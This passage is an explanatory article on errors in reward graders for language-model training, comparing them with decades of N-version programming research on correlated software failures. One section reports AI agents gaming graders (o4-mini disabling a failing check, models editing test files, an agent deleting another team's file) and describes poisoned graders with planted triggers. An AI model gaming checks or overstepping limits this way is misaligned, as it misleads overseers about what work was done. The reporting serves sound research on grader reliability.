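# Rebuilding reward graders independently: what a second implementation catches and what it misses

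## What a reward grader is and what it means to rebuild one

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose results a program can check. The model attempts a task several times, the program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scoring program is the grader, also called a verifier or a reward function. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, trace the name RLVR to Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe, and credit the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with making the approach popular. RLVR suits mathematics and programming well because their problems often already have an answer key or a set of tests.

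A grader costs little to run and needs no human annotators. But it is software, so it has defects, and the model learns from the grader's wrong verdicts as readily as from its right ones. One proposed defence is to have several teams separately write complete graders from the same specification (the document that defines what the grader must do), then compare the verdicts.

### A checker of mathematical answers

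A grader for mathematics problems, for example, reads the model's response and the reference answer from the answer key. It finds the final answer in the response, standardizes its notation, and compares it with the reference. It returns 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they are not, regardless of the reasoning that led to the answer.

Most of the work is in deciding whether two answers are equal, since 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number but different strings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits four checkers of this kind, one of which uses the usual solution. It compares the two answers first as strings, then as numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand, and finally tries symbolic algebra with SymPy, an open-source mathematics library.

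Suppose the right answer is 10,000 and the model writes eight responses, of which two end in 10,000. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, judges each response against the others in its group. Gupta and Joshi define the resulting score, the advantage, in a way that comes to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the grader's verdict on response $i$, $m$ and $s$ are the mean and the standard deviation of all the verdicts in the group, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two correct responses get about +1.73 each and the six others about −0.58. The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If all eight receive the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing. The truth enters this calculation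 only through the verdicts. Had the grader also accepted a response ending in 10,001, the algorithm would have reinforced it exactly as strongly as the two correct ones.

### False accepts and false rejects

Xin's three-stage checker makes that last error. It accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000, because the two differ by 0.01%, which is just within the tolerance. This is a false accept, meaning that the grader rewards an output that does not deserve it. The checker accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was 10,000 or more and rejected every one when it was lower. The overall acceptance rate, 16% of 1,287 such answers, does not reveal this threshold.

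A false reject is the opposite error, in which the grader withholds reward from an output that deserves it. Xin found that Math-Verify, Hugging Face's answer-checking library, could accept an expression and then reject the same expression with a full stop after it. Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures Xin counted against the library's default configuration. Other false rejects occur when two answers have the same meaning but are expressed differently. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which hand-written equivalence rules struggle to match. *TinyV* (2025) traces most of the false rejects it examined to ordinary words in the response or the reference answer.

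A checker can also crash. The three-stage checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct answers Xin gave it and accepted the rest. If the training code treats a crash as a zero, those correct answers become false rejects.

Checkers with hand-written rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi report, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Test suites for code tend to err by accepting wrong programs, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

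The effect on training has a simple form when errors strike at random. Let $a$ be the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts and $b$ the share of correct responses that it rejects. A correct response then earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the gap between them, which is what the model learns from, shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

When $J$ is positive, the model learns more slowly. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. Some models tolerate many grading errors. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.02% on a standard set of mathematics problems after training with the verdicts flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% after training with clean verdicts. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the verdicts were flipped, although the formula predicts only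 slower learning at that rate.

Errors that follow a pattern are different, because a model can learn the pattern. Egashira and colleagues, also in the survey, built a grader for arithmetic tasks in which the word "python" triggered a false accept. With this grader, the model solved 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 85.6% with a clean grader. When a false accept fired only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. The 10,001 fault is fairly harmless by this standard, since a model has to get very close to the right answer before it can benefit. Even a grader with a low overall error rate can contain a false accept that the model can reach and repeat, and whether it does matters most.

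### Bugs and poison

Egashira's team planted the "python" fault for an experiment. A careless programmer could have written the same line by accident, or an intruder could have added it so that training would ruin the model or teach it something its owner does not want. A grader that an intruder has altered in this way is called a poisoned grader.

Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, classed both ordinary bugs, which come from human mistakes and oversights, and malicious code, which consists of "deliberate design faults", as design faults. He argued that separately written versions help against both. A fault planted in one version shows up as a disagreement between versions, and an attacker would find it difficult to plant the same fault in a majority of them unnoticed.

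The argument is weaker for deliberate poisoning than for accidental bugs. Ordinary test inputs will trigger an accidental bug about as often as ordinary use does, but an attacker can choose a trigger that tests are unlikely to contain. Attacks that work through graders therefore need their own analysis, and it is easier to begin with a case in which nobody intended harm.

### An honest fault in a published experiment

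*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make models better at convincing people without making them better at the task. In RLHF, the grader is usually a second model, called the reward model, trained to predict human judgements. It has the same role in training as the answer checker.

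*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 ICLR blog post by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, re-examined that paper's code. The three had originally wanted to build on its experiments. In one of these, the model reads a long story, picks one of two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. They first reran the original code and got roughly the original result, with reward rising during training while accuracy slipped. But their trained models each gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the model from which the original training had started, which the paper's authors had released, answered B in 88.5% of cases.

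That led them to check the code, where they found two problems. First, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. Second, the model in training received only the opening of the story, because the code cut the text off after a few hundred tokens (word fragments). When the investigators had GPT-4o compare the cut and uncut stories, it classified some 86 to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to settle the question.

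They then gave both models the full story. To do this, they replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which has room for longer texts. They also let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The missing text may explain only part of the change, although ICLR Blogposts blames it entirely in its summary. In a further run, the investigators kept the new model but removed the story again. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the full story explains the gain in accuracy, while the other changes were enough to remove the misleading behaviour. The investigators corrected one of the original paper's settings and did not repeat its study with human judges. They accept its general point that optimising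 for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The paper's authors replied that they had limited the information on purpose, since human evaluators in practice often lack the full text too. Fluri and his colleagues answered that the paper never mentions this choice, and that the judges in the earlier work the authors cited had other aids.

Rerunning the code reproduced the result along with its faults, and only reading the code exposed them. A team writing a new grader from the instruction "reward the correct answer" would have had to ask where the story was, but a team whose specification listed only the question, the two answers and the argument as inputs would have built another grader without access to the story.

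### How readily models exploit weak grading

Capable models also find gaps in grading while working on a single task. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described a search through records of AI agents at work, held by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, for which they were writing. They call a solution "grader gaming" if it exploits a gap in the automated scoring without doing the intended task. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini had to repair a program in which an internal check was failing. The model disabled the check, and the tests passed. In another, GPT-4o had to crash a server through a particular security flaw, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding.

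Such successes were rare in those records, occurring in at least 0.2% of runs on a set of software repairs and at least 4.8% of runs on the security tasks. Failed attempts were much more common. For example, several models edited the test files, which had no effect because the scoring system restored the files before grading.

Newer models still cheat. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from the institute's security tests, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus, with 475 runs per model.

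Cheating rates differ widely between developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) adds rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

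These percentages include more than grader exploitation. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan also counts agents that overstep a boundary, such as one that freed disk space by deleting a file another team was still using. The British definition is similarly broad. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports an experiment closer to a grader's situation. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Once agents had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

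The pressure is even stronger in training than in these cases, where no model was being trained. If a model in training happens to produce a wrong response that the grader accepts, it gets a reward, and GRPO then makes that response more likely.

### N-version programming and its two uses

Checking a computation by doing it twice is an old idea. Avizienis quotes the science writer Dionysius Lardner, who in 1834 recommended giving the same calculation to "separate and independent computers" (people, at that date), preferably using different methods. Avizienis began work on a software equivalent at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975, first calling it redundant programming. He and Liming Chen published a paper on it in 1977, by then under the name N-version programming, and another in 1978. In N-version programming, two or more teams working without contact write programs from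 the same specification, and a supervising program runs all the versions on the same inputs and compares their results to find a consensus.

The idea came from hardware, where engineers had long installed duplicate parts in case one burnt out. Duplicates do not help with software, because copying a program copies its faults. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that two versions of a program would be much less likely to contain the same fault if they were written separately.

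A developer can use the method on graders before or during training. Before training, the team can run two or more versions on a large set of sample responses and investigate each disagreement to find and repair faults. This is known as back-to-back comparison. During training, the team can instead run at least three versions on every response and let the majority decide the reward. This leaves the faults in place, in the hope that the other versions will outvote them. Two versions are not enough for voting because, as Avizienis points out, a disagreement between them can reveal that something is wrong but not which version is right.

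Xin's four checkers illustrate both uses, although nobody wrote them from a common specification. When the reference answer is 10,000 and the response is 10,001, one checker accepts it and three reject it. In a comparison before training, somebody would look into the disagreement, find the loose tolerance and tighten it. In a vote during training, the response would get 0 by three votes to one, and the loose tolerance would remain in the code. Comparison can be laborious, though. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the correct answers Xin gave them.

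The versions may also agree because they are all wrong. On the whitespace and punctuation variants, the three-stage checker failed 694 times, and so did a checker that works quite differently, by cleaning up strings. The equal counts suggest, but do not prove, that both failed on the same inputs.

Agreement between two implementations is also weaker evidence of correctness for graders than for the flight-control programs that Avizienis had in mind. If two flight-control programs both fail on the same input, they may compute different wrong numbers, which reveals the error. A grader that returns only 0 or 1 can give only one wrong verdict on a response, so two such graders that are both wrong about the same response always agree.

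How much agreement between separately written graders proves depends on how often they fail together. Suppose each of two graders falsely accepts one wrong answer in a hundred. If their failures are independent, both will accept the same wrong answer about once in ten thousand. If the same fault causes the failures in both, they will do so once in a hundred, and comparing them will not reveal the error. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986 and found that separately written programs fail together far more often than the assumption predicts.

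## How often separately written programs fail together

By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg, and engineers had proposed similar pairs for shutting down nuclear reactors. The calculations behind these designs generally assumed that the programs would fail independently. A few earlier trials had turned up shared faults, but Knight and Leveson designed the first experiment to test the assumption itself, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They suspected that people solving the same hard problem tend to make the same mistakes, even when they work alone.

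### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Students in advanced computer science classes, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification, for a task that came from an aerospace company. Each program received up to 100 points representing radar echoes and tested them against fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether three consecutive points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the results using rules supplied with the input and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The specification required the programs to output their intermediate results too, so every run produced 241 values, made up of a 15-by-15 table of true-or-false values, a list of 15 more, and the launch decision. A grader similarly combines many small checks into one yes or no.

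Knight and Leveson used a specification from another research group's experiment and corrected the ambiguities that group had found. They told the students not to discuss the work, answered questions only by email, and sent the answer to everyone when a question exposed a general flaw in the specification. Because rounding differences had looked like failures in the earlier trial, they supplied a function that compared real numbers to six significant digits. Each student got 15 worked examples for debugging, and the finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. The inputs were different for each program, because a common test would have removed any shared faults it triggered.

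Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran the 27 programs on one million random inputs. A program was counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values differed from those of a reference program, which had run on several million cases in the earlier trial. This test would have missed any error shared by the reference and all 27 programs, but such errors could only make the true number of coincident failures higher than the number counted. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and by the paper's estimate, a million of them would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

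Individually, the programs were good. Six of the 27 never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. The average version failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, and on two of those, eight failed.

### The test of independence

Even independent programs sometimes fail on the same input by luck, so Knight and Leveson had to work out how often that should happen. Let $p_i$ be the share of the million inputs on which version $i$ failed. If the versions fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is the product of their separate chances of success:

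$$P_0 = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{27})$$

With the failure counts in the paper, this comes to about 0.981. To get the chance that exactly one version fails, take the same product, swap one version's chance of success for its chance of failure, do this for each version in turn, and add up the results:

$$P_1 = P_0\left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}+\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}+\cdots+\frac{p_{27}}{1-p_{27}}\right)$$

This is about 0.0187. Whatever remains is the chance that two or more fail:

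$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1 \approx 0.000126$$

Over $n$ = 1,000,000 inputs, independence therefore predicts about 126 coincident failures. The count would vary from one set of a million inputs to another, with a standard deviation of about 11. The last step is to see how many standard deviations separate the prediction from the observed count, $K$ = 1,255:

$$z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}} = 100.51$$

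If the model were right, $z$ would exceed 2.33 only one time in a hundred. The model assumes that a version is equally likely to fail on every test and that versions fail independently. The first assumption is reasonable for inputs drawn at random, so Knight and Leveson rejected the second.

Coincident failures were ten times as common as independence would predict. The large $z$ alone does not show an effect of this size, because with a million inputs even a trivial departure from independence could have produced one. About one failure in five occurred on an input where some other version also failed, compared with about one in 75 expected under independence.

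When only two versions are compared, the choice of versions matters a lot. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those too. If these had been graders that return only 0 or 1, comparing them would have exposed none of version 8's failures but about 600 of version 20's. Comparing all 27 versions would have exposed every failure, because on each input at least 19 were right, but hardly anyone can pay for that many.

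### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The unshared faults they describe are ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory. Another typed the index i where j belonged, so the program combined the x-coordinate of one point with the y-coordinate of another. This mistake caused only 1,297 failures in a million runs, so a test could easily miss it.

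The shared faults were subtler. Several of the fifteen conditions require a program to compare angles, and four programmers compared their cosines instead. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not to six significant digits, because the cosine barely changes near 0° and 180°. An angle of 179.99° is 3.14142 radians and one of 180° is 3.14159, so the supplied function distinguishes them, but both have a cosine of −1.00000. The four programs therefore failed in borderline cases, between 71 and 206 times each.

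Another shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can test this by computing the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The angle is 180° if that point is between the others and 0° if it is at one end. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. The omission caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed whenever the second did.

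The two faults differed greatly in how often they made programs fail together. Four programs contained the same cosine mistake, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Knight and Leveson later found programs that failed together because of faults with no visible similarity, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. Counting shared faults is therefore a poor way to estimate how often programs fail together.

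The authors did not blame the specification for either fault. They thought it more likely that some parts of the problem are hard for everybody, an idea that later probability models express as a "difficulty function". The students' questionnaires support this, since the authors found their answers about which parts had given them most trouble "surprisingly similar". Working at different universities did not prevent common faults either, since in a preliminary analysis every common fault involved versions from both universities.

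### The critics and the 1990 reply

Most of the criticism of the Knight and Leveson experiment came from UCLA, where N-version programming originated. Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued over several years that a better-run experiment would have produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson quoted their objections one by one and answered them somewhat angrily.

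Avizienis objected mainly to the experiment's method. He wrote that it had measured a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", whereas N-version programming is a rigorous procedure with its own rules. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition and the practice of two earlier UCLA experiments. They had not imposed any one development method on the students, but that did not mean the students had none. They also pointed to the quality of the programs, which failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an experiment Kelly had run at UCLA. They conceded that the comparison might be unfair because Kelly may have picked difficult inputs.

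Joseph said 200 acceptance inputs were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their programs before submitting them. The acceptance test was meant only to keep unsuitable programs out of the experiment, and a tougher one might have removed the faults under study. Joseph also objected to the million random inputs as a form of testing. Knight and Leveson answered that these inputs simulated use of the programs rather than testing them, and were drawn from a pattern of inputs that people at Boeing considered realistic.

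In his version of the objection, Kelly implied that systematic testing removes related faults. Knight and Leveson cited Timothy Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggested that this was because testers overlook the same cases as programmers. The critics' own figures, from a UCLA study of six versions in six languages, lend this some support. The researchers removed 82 faults before acceptance, including one identical pair. Testing after acceptance found five more, again including one identical pair. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that faults that survive testing are more likely to be shared.

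Avizienis and Lyu also contrasted the size of the two experiments. Knight and Leveson's specification was six pages long, and one student had implemented it in 327 lines, while UCLA's ran to 64 pages and took at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that both programs were small by industrial standards, since a medium-sized program has 50,000 lines or more. They added that UCLA's specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ. The UCLA team had itself concluded that part of its specification was too detailed.

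Avizienis also criticized the rules meant to keep the programmers apart. Knight and Leveson replied that their rules were the same as UCLA's and that some of their programmers were also 3,000 miles apart, yet all the correlated failures involved versions from both universities. Avizienis also noted that UCLA had paid its programmers for a full summer's work, while Knight and Leveson's had done a class project. Knight and Leveson did not see why that would make shared mistakes less likely. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and that person's program had failures that correlated with those in a program by a student who had none.

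Joseph's last objection was that a voting system gives a wrong result only if a majority of its versions make *similar* errors, whereas the experiment counted any simultaneous errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no answer when it should has also failed. They had also repeated the vote on each of the 241 values separately and got identical results. The dispute hardly matters for graders with only two possible verdicts, because graders that are wrong on the same case must give the same wrong verdict.

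Some of the criticism remains valid despite these answers. The programmers were all students, and each wrote a version of the same small program. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged in 1986 that their result might not extend to other programs. But the critics had no contrary measurements. The six-language study counted faults, not failures, and never tested for independence. It would take an experiment to find out whether a more disciplined process would make versions fail independently, and NASA had done one by 1990.

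### NASA's twenty versions

In 1985, NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned 20 versions of a more demanding program, part of an aircraft's navigation system. The program estimates acceleration from eight sensors mounted on the four triangular faces of a small pyramid-like block, and it has to identify any broken sensors. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, including Knight and Kelly, published the main results in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

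Sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified the versions. Each version had to pass 75 acceptance tests and then a 1,196-case certification test before the researchers ran it on 920,746 inputs. The development method was close to the one UCLA favoured, but according to the 1990 reply, the researchers reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, that the versions did not fail independently.

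*Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, a report by two NASA contractors (Walker and Caglayan, 1991), gives the detailed counts. Seven versions never failed. At least two versions failed together on 21,545 inputs, and the most that failed at once was again eight.

Two bad versions, one from UCLA and one from Illinois, account for at least 20,000 of those inputs. Their mistakes were different. The first set a variable to the wrong starting value, and the second left its best estimate of the acceleration unset after reporting that the system had failed. By chance, the two would have failed together on only about 2,400 inputs. Even with this pair set aside, the versions did not fail independently. Three or more versions failed together on 372 inputs, where the individual failure rates predict fewer than ten.

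One shared mistake involved finding a broken sensor. The program checks each pair of faces for consistency, which makes six checks. If one face is bad, the three checks that involve it fail. Sometimes, however, four checks failed, and five teams at three universities did not handle that case properly. Walker and Caglayan explain that the programmers had generally assumed such situations would never occur. The mistake about three points on a line was the same kind of oversight.

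Programs can fail together even when their errors are unrelated, because those errors can affect the same inputs. Walker and Caglayan list 14 pairs of versions whose correlated failures they could attribute to related misconceptions and 17 pairs in which unrelated errors caused coincident failures. They also compared programs by university and found that spreading the work over several sites did little to prevent related errors.

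### An experiment with few coincident failures

Failures in separately written programs need not be dependent. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, describe 34 new versions of NASA's program, written in 2002 by teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Lyu was one of the critics from UCLA, and Vouk had worked on the NASA experiment. The students worked from a corrected specification, and their programs had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests.

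Thirty of the 34 versions then made no errors on 100,000 inputs. The other four failed 4,731 times in total. There were 57 inputs on which two versions failed together, and none on which three did. If the four versions had failed independently, their failure counts would predict about 63 coincidences, so Knight and Leveson's test would not have rejected independence here.

The overall figure hides differences between pairs of programs. One pair failed together 25 times, where eight would be expected by chance, while another never did, where 17 would be expected. Four faulty programs are also too few to settle much. All 57 coincident failures involved the same poor version, whose programmers had hard-coded intermediate results for particular test cases. Still, the experiment suggests that a clean specification and thorough testing can leave few faults that could coincide. In 2026, researchers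 returned to the original missile problem and had AI coding agents write the versions.

### Whether redundancy helped anyway

Programs don't have to fail independently for a majority vote to help. Three that often fail together may still do better by voting than one alone, and on average they did. The table gives the failure rates of the average single version and the average group of three, where a group fails if at least two of its members do.

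| Experiment | Versions | Inputs | One version | Three, by majority | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly's at UCLA | 18 | 100 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 times |
| NASA, as given in the 1990 reply | 20 | 920,746 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |
| NASA, from the counts of Walker and Caglayan | 20 | 920,746 | 0.0053 | 0.0004 | 13 times |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 1,000,000 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 19 times |
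| Cai and colleagues | 34 | 100,000 | 0.0014 | 0.000003 | 460 times |

The two rows for NASA differ because the published figures do not agree. The failure counts are more reliable, and they give a gain less than half as large. The last row shows a gain of about 460 times, whereas Cai and colleagues report about 15,000. They divided the 57 coincidences by the 5,984 possible groups of three. But any two versions belong to 32 of those groups, and when both fail they outvote the third member in each. Counting all 32 groups for each coincidence gives about 0.3 failures per group in 100,000 inputs, and so the lower gain.

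A developer will have only one group of versions, and it could fail more often than the average for all possible groups. In Knight and Leveson's data, versions 3 and 20 failed together on 325 inputs. Any group containing both would therefore have failed at least 325 times, more often than 19 of the 27 versions did alone.

Much of the average gain also came from outvoting a single bad program. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) recalculated the failure rates without the worst of the 27 versions. The average rate for a single version halved, from 0.00070 to 0.00035, while the rate for groups of three fell only from 0.000037 to 0.000032. Voting therefore reduced the failure rate by a factor of 11 instead of 19. The excluded version failed on almost 1% of inputs, so a developer could hope to find and repair it by ordinary testing, or by comparing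 it with a second version before use.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one

In 1997 Hatton argued in *IEEE Software* that money is better spent on writing second and third versions of a program than on improving the first. As Littlewood and colleagues summarise his case, he accepted that versions fail together more often than independence predicts. But he reckoned that three versions of ordinary quality with a majority vote would still be more reliable than a single state-of-the-art version that took the same effort, because the gain from voting exceeds the difference in quality. He also concluded that this advantage grows as the required reliability rises.

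The further claim depends on how the gain from voting changes as the versions improve. Littlewood and colleagues studied this using existing data. For the 27 missile programs, they imitated a better development process by removing the worst versions one at a time and recalculating the gain. It fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 47 after nine and 92 after fifteen. When they imitated a worse process by removing the best versions, the gain mostly fell. These results are roughly what Hatton expected.

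NASA's data showed the opposite, with voting helping least where the programs were most reliable. The researchers ran the programs under six conditions, which differed in how many sensors had already failed and whether another failed during the run. In the condition where the average version failed least, 38 times in a million, voting in groups of three cut the failure rate by a factor of only about 2. Where the average version failed on 0.6% of inputs, the factor was 64, and where it failed on 2.9%, it was 12.

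Neither calculation is a proper test of Hatton's idea, as Littlewood and colleagues admit. Discarding bad programs is not the same as developing better ones, and NASA's six conditions compare easy inputs with hard ones for the same programs. But their own modelling also allowed dependence between versions to rise or fall as reliability improves, and an earlier simulation in which Popov took part found that it rose. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell in advance which will happen in a particular project, so diversity is not always the more cost-effective choice. That leaves Hatton's comparison open. Three mediocre versions may well beat one good one, but a developer would have to measure how often the three fail together to know.

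### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

For a majority vote among three versions, the calculation that independence makes possible is a short one. Write $P_{12}$ for the chance that versions 1 and 2 both fail on an input, and $P_{123}$ for the chance that all three do. The vote goes wrong when at least two fail, which has the probability

$$P_{\text{vote}} = P_{12} + P_{13} + P_{23} - 2P_{123}.$$

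The last term corrects for inputs on which all three versions fail, which would otherwise be counted three times. If the versions fail independently and each has failure rate $p$, every joint probability is a product, and the formula becomes $3p^2 - 2p^3$. For the missile programs, with $p$ = 0.0007, this gives about 0.0000015. The measured rate was 25 times higher. Using three versions therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of 19, rather than the factor of nearly 500 expected if failures were independent.

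Unless versions fail independently, we can infer very little about how often they fail together from their separate failure rates. Suppose three versions each fail with probability $p$. If no two ever fail together, a majority vote never goes wrong. If every failure of one version comes with a failure of exactly one other, the vote goes wrong with probability $1.5p$, which is worse than using a single version.

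Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed how easily testing could mislead someone into thinking that versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails about once in 10,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing, about 8,800 hours, would most likely reveal no coincident failure, so the versions would look independent. Multiplying their failure rates would then give the voted system a failure rate of three in a hundred million per hour, but the true rate would be over 300 times higher.

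Butler and Finelli were writing about aircraft and reactors, where regulators want failure rates below one in ten million hours or even one in a billion. They argued that at such low rates, experiments can refute the assumption of independence but never confirm it, because the necessary tests would take centuries. But many graders misjudge one response in a hundred or a thousand, which is often enough for a developer to measure joint failures directly, by running both graders on several thousand responses whose correct verdicts are known and counting the ones that both get wrong.

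Such a count applies only to responses like those in the sample. Knight, Leveson and the NASA team drew their inputs at random, whereas training changes which responses the graders receive. A false accept that two graders share may be too rare to appear in a sample of several thousand responses but become common once the model learns to exploit it. A measured joint failure rate, unlike the product of the graders' separate error rates, can therefore justify some extra confidence in the pair, but only on ordinary responses.

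## Why separate teams make the same mistakes

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) proved that when some inputs are harder to get right than others, programs from completely isolated teams will, on average, fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Shared failures therefore do not prove that the teams talked to each other or copied from the same source.

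They illustrated the idea with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. Someone picks a condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². Neither coin affects the other, but both are tossed under the same condition, just as two programs are run on the same input.

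### The difficulty function

To apply this to software, let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the next input is $x$. For a grader, this input distribution describes how often each kind of response arrives. The programs that teams might write from the specification form a population, and each has some probability of being the one that a team produces. Commissioning a version is therefore like drawing a program from this population at random.

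The difficulty function $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on input $x$. If a hundred teams wrote graders and 30 of them rejected "180 minutes" when the reference answer was "3 hours", the difficulty of that response would be about 0.3.

The chance that one random program fails on one random input is the average difficulty, with each input weighted by how often it occurs:

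$$P(\text{one fails}) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x) = E[\theta]$$

Now let a second team write a version without any contact with the first. On a particular input $x$, each version fails with probability $\theta(x)$, and neither draw influences the other, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\theta(x)^2 = E[\theta^2]$$

The variance of a quantity measures how much it varies, and equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore

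$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product of the two failure rates, and the second is the error from using that product alone. The error is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee point out that anyone who multiplies failure rates implicitly assumes equal difficulty, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

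The derivation already assumes that the teams are perfectly separated. Keeping programmers apart stops one team's mistakes from spreading to another, but it does not make hard inputs easier.

Dividing by $E[\theta]$ gives the chance that the second version fails when the first has failed:

$$P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first failed}) = E[\theta] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]}$$

When one version fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is hard, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too. In the counts Knight and Leveson published for the 27 missile programs, an average pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. If the programs had failed independently, squaring the average failure rate would give about 0.5 in a million.

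### An example with five inputs

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of this research, gives an example small enough to check by hand. There are only five possible inputs and four possible programs. The percentages in the table are the chances that a team writes each program.

| Input | How often it occurs | Program 1 (10%) | Program 2 (20%) | Program 3 (40%) | Program 4 (30%) | Difficulty |
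|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.99 | correct | correct | correct | correct | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 0.001 | fails | correct | correct | correct | 0.1 |
| $x_3$ | 0.004 | correct | fails | fails | correct | 0.6 |
| $x_4$ | 0.0045 | fails | fails | fails | correct | 0.7 |
| $x_5$ | 0.0005 | correct | correct | correct | fails | 0.3 |

The difficulty of an input is the sum of the percentages of the programs that fail on it. For $x_4$, that is 10% + 20% + 40%, or 0.7. Multiplying each difficulty by how often the input occurs and adding up gives the failure rate of one version:

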